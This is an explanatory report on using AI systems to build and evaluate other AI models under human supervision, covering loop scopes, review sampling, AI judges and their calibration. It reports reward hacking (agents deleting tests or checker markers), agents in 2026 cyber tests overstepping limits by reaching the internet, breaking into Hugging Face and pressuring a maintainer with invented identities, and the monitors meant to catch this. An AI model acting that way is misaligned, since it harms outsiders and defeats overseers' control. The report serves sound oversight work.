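# Using AI systems to evaluate and improve other AI models under human supervision

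## What it means for AI systems to help build other AI systems

AI developers use existing models to help build new ones. A model can write training code, produce practice examples, grade another model's answers, test that model for dangerous behaviour and run experiments on how to train it better, while people set the goal and decide what to keep. Using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers is called AI research automation. During 2026 it grew from an aid for individual programmers into a large part of the daily work at the leading companies.

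### How a model is made, and where other models come in

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. Pretraining sets these weights. The network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Other models help prepare the training text by filtering out junk, labelling documents and writing extra text where good material is scarce.

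Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. In the simplest form, the model learns to imitate good answers. People used to write these answers, but now a stronger model often does. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The reward may come from an automated test, such as checking whether a program runs, or from a reward model, which predicts which outputs people would prefer.

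Developers next evaluate the model, measuring what it can do and looking for faults. Other models write test questions, play the part of a user and grade the replies. The company then decides whether to release the model to the public, with whatever safeguards it thinks necessary. Models can review code and draft documents for that decision, but according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

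Real projects often return to earlier stages. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore sorts the work by kind instead: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI applied this scheme to the output of its own coding agents. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

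### The working vocabulary

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at repairing faulty software. The team needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, a standard one, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and accepts a repair if the project's own tests pass. The team may also collect 1,000 bugs of its own and set aside 200 as a held-out set, which it doesn't use to train models or choose between them. A model that does well on the other 800 but badly on the held-out set has probably memorised its training material. The tests supply the ground truth, a correct answer from a source independent of the models being evaluated.

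No test exists for some qualities, such as whether a repair comes with a clear explanation. For these, the team can use an AI judge, a model that scores or ranks another model's outputs in place of a human rater. The judge might compare two explanations and pick the clearer one. Tests and judges are both verifiers, a term for any check on an output, from a formal proof checker to a model's assessment of its own work.

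An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. A chatbot that suggests a code fix in a single reply is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when its software lets it open files, edit them, run the tests and try again until they pass. The agent could also make the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

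These pieces combine into a supervised loop, in which AI systems repeatedly propose, make or score changes to a model, while people set the goal and decide which changes to keep. For example, an agent might try five changes to the training recipe on small models each night. A test suite and an AI judge score the results, and in the morning a researcher adopts one change or none.

### What improves, and who checks it

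*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts their methods along two axes. One axis is what improves: the system's behaviour in use (393 papers), the model's weights through training (340), the evaluator that defines "better" (318) or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The other axis is how far people have left the loop. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal of improvement arises automatically, for example from a test suite or a reward model, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Some familiar practices fall on the two axes like this:

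| Practice | What improves | Place of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher reviews each piece of training code that a model writes | Research process | In the loop |
| A chatbot rereads its draft and corrects it with no outside check | Behaviour in use | Closed loop |
| A model trains on coding tasks that a test suite scores, and staff audit the result | Weights | On the loop |
| Staff compare an AI judge with human ratings and approve each change to its instructions | Evaluator | In the loop |
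| A system rewrites its own judge and retrains on the new scores, with no review | Evaluator and weights | Closed loop |

The second row is harmless enough, so a closed loop is not dangerous just because it is closed. The last row is riskier because the system can also change its evaluator. "Better" only has meaning relative to some evaluator, so a rising score may then reflect an easier test.

Nearly all the surveyed work sits on the middle rung, with an automatic signal and a human auditor. Chen and colleagues also rank verifiers by strength and find that improvement is most convincing where the verifier is strong. Their survey has gaps that matter for judging company practice. It covers published papers, 74% of them from 2026, so it includes laboratories' internal work only where they have published it. Chen and colleagues also take the objective as given on both axes, so a loop can have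 a human at every step and still optimize for a goal that is no longer right.

### From human raters to research agents

At first, people supplied the judgement in these loops directly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on human choices between pairs of behaviours, and in 2022 OpenAI used paid raters' rankings of answers to turn a raw language model into one that followed instructions. Human rating is slow and expensive, and late in 2022 Anthropic replaced part of it with feedback from a model that compared answers against a written list of principles. Models came into engineering work separately. *When AI builds itself* describes this change at Anthropic, where staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots from 2023, coding agents wrote and edited whole files from 2025, and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. In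 April 2026 the company published a project in which agents designed every experiment on a problem in AI safety, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

### How much of the work AI does now

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" here means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) relays the company's example of a data pipeline that fails overnight. An engineer gives Claude the report and tells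 it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. This was a steep change from February, when Claude led none of the work according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), or under 1% according to 吕.

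IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level. The 26% figure is therefore an AI's judgement of Anthropic's own product, based on a sample that Anthropic chose. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, and Epoch AI says the same of its scale. The jump from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be explained by where the line is drawn, but the difference between 26% and, say, 20% could well be.

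On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. That ratio counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the agents' total. The record of successful tasks is more informative. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

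In an interview on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu added that Google would keep human oversight in place to reduce the risks. The laboratory had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The company's safety report on one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, states that AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

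The volume of work that agents produce strains human supervision. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The company's monitoring also relies on triage. IT之家 reports that automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer.

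People also choose what to work on, though whether they will continue to do so is disputed. One objection to all these figures is that choosing the problem is the most important part of research. Anthropic replies that AI progress is mostly incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Automating that execution would therefore speed up progress even if models never acquire good judgement. Anthropic also has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had gone badly, the result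 shows that models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

The share of research tasks that are automated does not determine how much faster research progresses, because the tasks that resist automation take up more and more of the researchers' time and computing power stays limited. The speed-up has to be measured separately, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set out to do from outside the company.

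### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation better than the last at making the next. Companies now use the term for quite different things. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some apply it whenever AI feeds into improving a model, while others apply it only when AI does the work fully autonomously.

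Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. By that standard, RSI has not arrived. DeepMind chief Kavukcuoglu uses the term more broadly, applying it to systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. OpenAI's usage falls somewhere between. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, paraphrases it as AI helping to develop more capable AI that can contribute to further advances, but OpenAI also writes of "full RSI", which it does not yet know how to reach safely.

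Chen and colleagues instead distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI), which changes both the system and the criteria for improvement. Their distinction does not depend on the amount of human labour involved.

Three cases show how much these definitions differ. An engineer who pasted a chatbot's code into a training script in 2024 was taking part in RSI only under the broad definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in Fortune, makes a similar point when he says a kind of RSI has been going on for years. A system that designs and trains its successor with no human involved, but using an exam that people wrote and the system cannot alter, meets Anthropic's definition, though Chen and colleagues would still consider it bounded. If the system can also rewrite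 the exam, it meets every definition.

Kavukcuoglu can therefore say that RSI has helped develop Gemini while Anthropic says that RSI does not exist yet, and they may both be right about the facts. The choice of definition matters in practice when a company or government promises to act once RSI begins. It would already have to act under the broad definition, but under the strict one it might not have to until people no longer play any part in the work.

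## Setting the limits of a loop and the points where people decide

People control a supervised loop mostly through decisions they make before it starts. Once an agent is running experiments overnight, the team depends on the limits it has already built and on the points where the agent must stop and wait for an answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). A small loop needs far less documentation, but someone still has to write down what the agent may access or change.

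### What to write down

Consider again the agent that tries five changes to a training recipe each night, here on small models that learn to repair faulty software. The written scope for this loop could fit on one page:

| Item | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| What the agent may change | The training script, its settings and the mix of training data, in the agent's own copy of the code |
| What stays fixed | The goal, the 200 held-out bugs, the program that runs the tests, the AI judge and its instructions |
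| Compute | Five training runs a night, with a cap on total processor hours |
| Data and network | Read-only access to the other 800 bugs, no internet, no servers shared with other projects |
| Stop conditions | Budget spent, three failed runs in a row, or any attempt to reach the held-out bugs or the network |
| Logs | Every command, code change and score, failed runs included, in storage that the agent cannot alter |
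| Approval | A named researcher adopts changes, the team lead approves any larger run, and a named person on call can stop the loop |

The fixed parts need a technical barrier as well as an instruction. An agent that can write to the test folder can change the tests, regardless of its prompt. One simple barrier is to keep the tests and the judge on a separate machine that accepts a finished model and returns a score.

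A held-out set can also become less reliable through repeated use, even without tampering. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of repairing each of the 200 held-out bugs, and the agent tries 100 changes that make no difference. The best of the 100 will still score about 59% by luck. A researcher who picked it by its held-out score would adopt a useless change and report a nine-point gain. The loop should therefore use the other 800 bugs to choose between changes, and the scope should specify how often anyone may look at the held-out score.

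The compute cap limits how far the agent can get before a person checks its work, but only if the cap also covers any other agents that the agent starts. The team has to list shared servers under network access, as well as the open internet, because a server that the agent can reach may itself be online. The stop conditions should let the agent give up on a task that turns out to be impossible. Restarting the loop should require separate approval, because the person who stopped it may not yet know what went wrong.

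### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a working program and an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns a score. Gemini models propose edits, the system scores each edited program, and the models build on the best ones in the next round. DeepMind reported that one resulting program, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up by 23% a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini thus helped speed up the training of its own successors, but people defined what counted as an improvement.

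Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese essay on how to regulate self-improving AI, argues that an automated improvement loop only works for problems with a quick, unambiguous automatic check. A function can test whether a program runs faster, but nobody can write a comparable one for whether a model has become more honest.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia presented in the same month, can change more of itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It starts from a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the software around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it edit its own software, and scores the new version on coding tasks. Versions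 that still work join the archive even if they are mediocre, because one may lead to a later breakthrough.

The developers reported that after 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%, and the score on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model, the benchmarks and the rule for picking agents from the archive stayed the same, so the whole gain came from better tools and ways of working. Chen and colleagues would call both this loop and AlphaEvolve bounded, because the evaluator stays outside the system.

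The developers also described a side experiment in which one version of the agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that a checking program looked for, which were in code the agent could edit. Keeping a test unchanged therefore also requires protecting the records it depends on.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts kinds of self-improvement by which of five parts the system may change: weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that learns from its own answers changes the data too, and one that generates its own rewards also changes the objective. The paper places AlphaEvolve in a class of systems that can change everything except the training data. This is consistent with AlphaEvolve's fixed evaluation function, because a search program can invent a new training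 objective for a small model while a score written by people still determines which inventions survive. A written scope that mentions the "objective" therefore needs to specify which one it means.

Meta's HyperAgents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by modifying the part of the system that makes the modifications. Huxiu notes that people still supply the test environment and computing resources, and that the underlying model does not change.

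### Sorting loops by risk

A company with hundreds of loops can't give each of them the same attention. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, looks for a way to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Assessing configurations is more useful than assessing models, because the same model can be harmless in a loop with a fixed test and no network access, and dangerous in a loop with network access and no fixed test. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to work out risk thresholds and escalation pathways with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. According to the initiative, there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should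 be.

The Huxiu essay, from July 2026, offers a complete scheme with five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the scheme requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatic optimization towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and modifies its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, compulsory outside testing |
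| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | In principle, a ban on unsupervised development, with the strictest security and a joint international assessment for every experiment |

AlphaEvolve would sit at level 2. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably belongs at level 3 because it rewrites its own software, even though its benchmarks are fixed. The overnight loop is harder to place, because people set its goal but the agent thinks up the changes. If thinking up changes counts as proposing hypotheses, every team with such a loop would need outside testing, a heavy burden for work that is now routine. People would probably argue more about the line between levels 2 and 3 than about the ban at level 5.

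The scheme also has four gates, or points where the loop cannot continue by itself. They restrict the AI's permission to modify itself and do original research, control its access to key resources, separate the stages of the loop so that no single system can complete it, and require human approval of every major change. Separating the stages deals most directly with the danger of a system changing its own evaluator. This gate leaves open whether two copies of one model count as a single system, which matters at a company like Anthropic, where one Claude often assesses another's work. Huxiu criticizes the proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from a model's capability and the catastrophes it could cause, without breaking up the loop itself.

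In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on a much simpler rule, under which people must explicitly approve, and help with, any step by which an AI system copies or improves itself. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, accept the rule but point out that approval is meaningless if the person giving it does not understand the work. How well the rule works therefore depends largely on what people review before they approve.

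### Approving every change, approving at gates or reviewing a sample

A researcher can read every change if the agent makes only five a night. Weston and Foerster want people to stay this close to the work, with AI as a collaborator at every step, because each step is a chance to steer. But the reading takes longer as the agent produces more, and even close reading can miss how changes combine. Twenty changes that each look harmless can add up to a training recipe that nobody would have approved as a whole.

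The alternative is to let the loop run until it reaches a gate. A good place for a gate is before a decision that is expensive or hard to reverse, such as moving from small models to a large one, opening a network connection, or using a recipe for a model that customers will rely on. The approver then has to review hundreds of changes at once, usually from a summary that an AI may have written. Bodkin and colleagues try to make this manageable by defining the unit of review, which they call a "contribution", by its purpose and effect. A contribution might be one completed experiment or one change to a training recipe, even if it took hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

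A team can estimate how often agents make flawed changes by reviewing a random sample. Suppose agents made 10,000 changes last month, and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no flaws. If the true share of flawed changes is p, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones is about (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the changes are flawed. When a reviewer finds no flaws, statisticians approximate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of changes checked.

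This assumes that the reviewer spots every flaw. If reviewers catch only half of them, the chance that a sample of n changes looks clean becomes (1 − p/2)^n. The team then needs 600 clean samples to claim the same 1%, and with 300 it can only claim 2%. A larger sample doesn't help with flaws that reviewers never recognise. A team can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known flaws and seeing how many they find, although an agent that deliberately hides a flaw may hide it better than the people who planted the test cases.

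Neither figure limits how bad a flaw can be. If one percent of 10,000 changes are flawed, those 100 could all be misspelt comments, or 99 could be misspelt comments and one could switch off a safety test. A reviewer who checks 300 of the 10,000 has a 3% chance of drawing that one change. By the same shortcut, bounding the flaw rate at one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean samples, three times the month's output. So sampling suits frequent, minor errors, and people should still read every change that affects permissions, monitoring or the judge.

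The sample also has to be random. At Anthropic, automated systems select about 50 suspicious transcripts each week for a human reviewer. This is a sensible way to find problems, but even if the reviewer found none in a week, the calculation above would not apply to the rest of the agents' work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which combines sampling with a gate. Independent auditors pick a contribution and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work, and be familiar with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain the model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. If the team fails, it must stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until it has fixed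 the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authorization to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes continued work depend on such a test. The audit would catch people who had stopped following their agents' work, but it could miss a flawed experiment that the team explains fluently.

### How much people can review

All these arrangements depend on people having the time and inclination to check the work. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at an ordinary software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally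 review before it joins the main codebase.

The company reached this point in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated review covered more of the changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

Yet the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the code was good and reviewers were right to approve it, but developers can only reverse or fix flaws that somebody notices. Customers tend to complain about errors in their software, while an error in a training recipe may only make a model slightly worse or a test score slightly misleading. The flat rates are therefore weaker reassurance for AI research than for this company.

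Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose and human review comments per line fell. There were far fewer comments per line for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Comments are a crude measure of review, since a careful reader with no objections leaves none, but reviewers are unlikely to have become so much more satisfied just as the volume of code surged.

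Reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments with a person involved, and between 13% and 23% let it generate comments on its own. Interviews suggest that developers turned to AI review because the volume of changes was growing, though the survey's correlations can't establish the cause. When AI commented on pull requests they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. However, a quarter used AI to decide which changes to look at, so a model influences what those reviewers see.

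Reliance on AI may also erode the skills that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments from 2026 in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. Researchers at the leading companies report a similar effect in themselves. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that colleagues in all parts of the work increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and admitted to barely looking at raw code any more. These remarks are anecdotal, but the people making them know the work well and have little reason to exaggerate their own inattention.

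In a 1996 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automation. This is a good reason to put a person's name beside each approval in the scope. It is only a partial remedy, though, because accountability doesn't give reviewers more time, and a reviewer with twice the load may still approve code without reading it.

### Two tests in which limits were missing

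In July 2026, agents went far beyond their assigned tasks in two separate cybersecurity tests. Both tests measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and the organisers of both had deliberately lowered some of the models' usual safeguards.

In the first incident, at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone and offline reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missing limits.

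The network limit was incomplete because the test machines, which had no direct internet access, could reach an online server that supplied software packages. The agents also had no good way to give up on a task. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

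OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, so this estimate probably overstates how well the early July system would have performed. The test also ran without the instructions and control software that surround the models in public products. In a later evaluation, adding the ChatGPT versions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

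The easiest failure to prevent was probably the poor communication between staff. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity crashed the shared server on 4 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again, but OpenAI began to stop the runs only after a security alert on 19 July. If someone had needed to explain the agents' behaviour before approving a restart, the earlier warning would have been more likely to reach the right people.

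OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*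 (2026).

The second case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

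Here the agents had no network limit, because AISI had left the internet open so that they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A written scope can go out of date in the same way, so it should expire when a team swaps in a stronger model. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and found the problem only through its general security systems, three days after the behaviour began. In some runs, set-up errors made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI had also not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction.

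An instruction might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A limit set only in the prompt therefore works only if the model applies it correctly. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and its teams now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default.

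## Grading with an AI judge and checking the judge against people

An AI judge can be wrong even when a written scope stops an agent from altering it. Suppose the judge in the overnight loop reads the explanation that comes with each software repair and decides whether it is clear enough to pass. If the judge is biased towards long explanations, the loop will keep picking models that write long ones, and scores will rise without the explanations getting clearer. Training a model on the judge's scores makes this worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. The team needs people to grade some of the same explanations to discover this bias.

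### How to build a judge

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains the question, the answer to grade, the criteria and the format of the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped popularize the method and compared single scores, pairwise comparisons and grading against a reference answer. Many newer benchmarks use a written rubric.

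| Design | What the judge does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single score | Gives one answer a mark, for example from 1 to 10 | Cheap, because each answer needs one verdict | Misses small differences, and marks can shift when the judge model changes |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two answers or declares a tie | Picks up small differences | The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can matter |
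| Written rubric | Checks an answer against a list of criteria | Shows where an answer failed, so people can check each point | Ignores anything the rubric leaves out |
| Reference answer | Compares the answer with a known good one | Helps when the judge might get the question wrong itself | Needs a correct reference, which open-ended tasks often lack |

A team can combine these designs. For example, the overnight loop could score every explanation with a rubric and then compare explanations from the two best models in pairs.

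Reference answers help even when the judge can solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, sometimes on questions it answered correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. Asking it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. Giving it a reference solution it had produced earlier, without seeing the answers, reduced them to 3.

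Some judges also do better when asked to reason before giving a verdict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right answer 74% of the time with a minimal prompt and 87% when it first had to analyse the answers step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well either way.

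The team can also run the same judge several times or take a vote among different models. Repeated runs average out random variation but not a bias that every run shares. A panel of different models can cancel some individual biases, but models often make the same mistakes, so nine judges can provide much less information than nine independent votes.

### Calibrating the judge with human labels

Calibration starts with a random sample of the answers that the judge will grade. At least two people grade each answer independently by the judge's criteria, without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge decided. Seeing the judge's decision can influence their grades. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4 verdicts that differed from their own choices, people were willing to change their choices in 34% of cases. Labels collected after people see the verdict would partly measure how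 persuasive the judge is.

The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement. If people pass 80% of explanations, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 80% of the time without having read a word. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each passed their usual share of explanations but chose them at random. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 80%, so κ is 0. If the judge and the people each pass 80% of explanations, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. An observed agreement of 84% then gives κ = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

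The team should compare this figure with how often people agree with each other, which is roughly the most it can expect from a judge. A judge can sometimes score higher. In a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Such a gap can arise because experts make mistakes. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and even a perfect judge will agree with an expert only 70% of the time. The test doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts, because it used just ten pairs of reports and the judge's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

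A judge can also do badly on one group of answers even when its overall figure is good. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, checked for this by having three people grade 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing the request. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between people and judges. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, κ between a judge and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion.

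*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports the most worrying subgroup result for a loop that improves AI systems. One judge, GPT-5.4-mini, passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on human-written solutions but failed the same test on AI-written ones. The correlation between judge and human scores for correctness of the result was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on AI-written ones. The replacement test used very few reviewers, so its results are tentative. Still, a team whose judge will grade only AI output should calibrate it on AI output.

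### How closely judges match people

The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues is the source of the common claim that AI judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A development loop mostly compares a model with a slightly altered copy, so it falls at the low end of that range.

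Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026, producing about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. That can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78 if the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called ties, which the percentages leave out but κ apparently includes.

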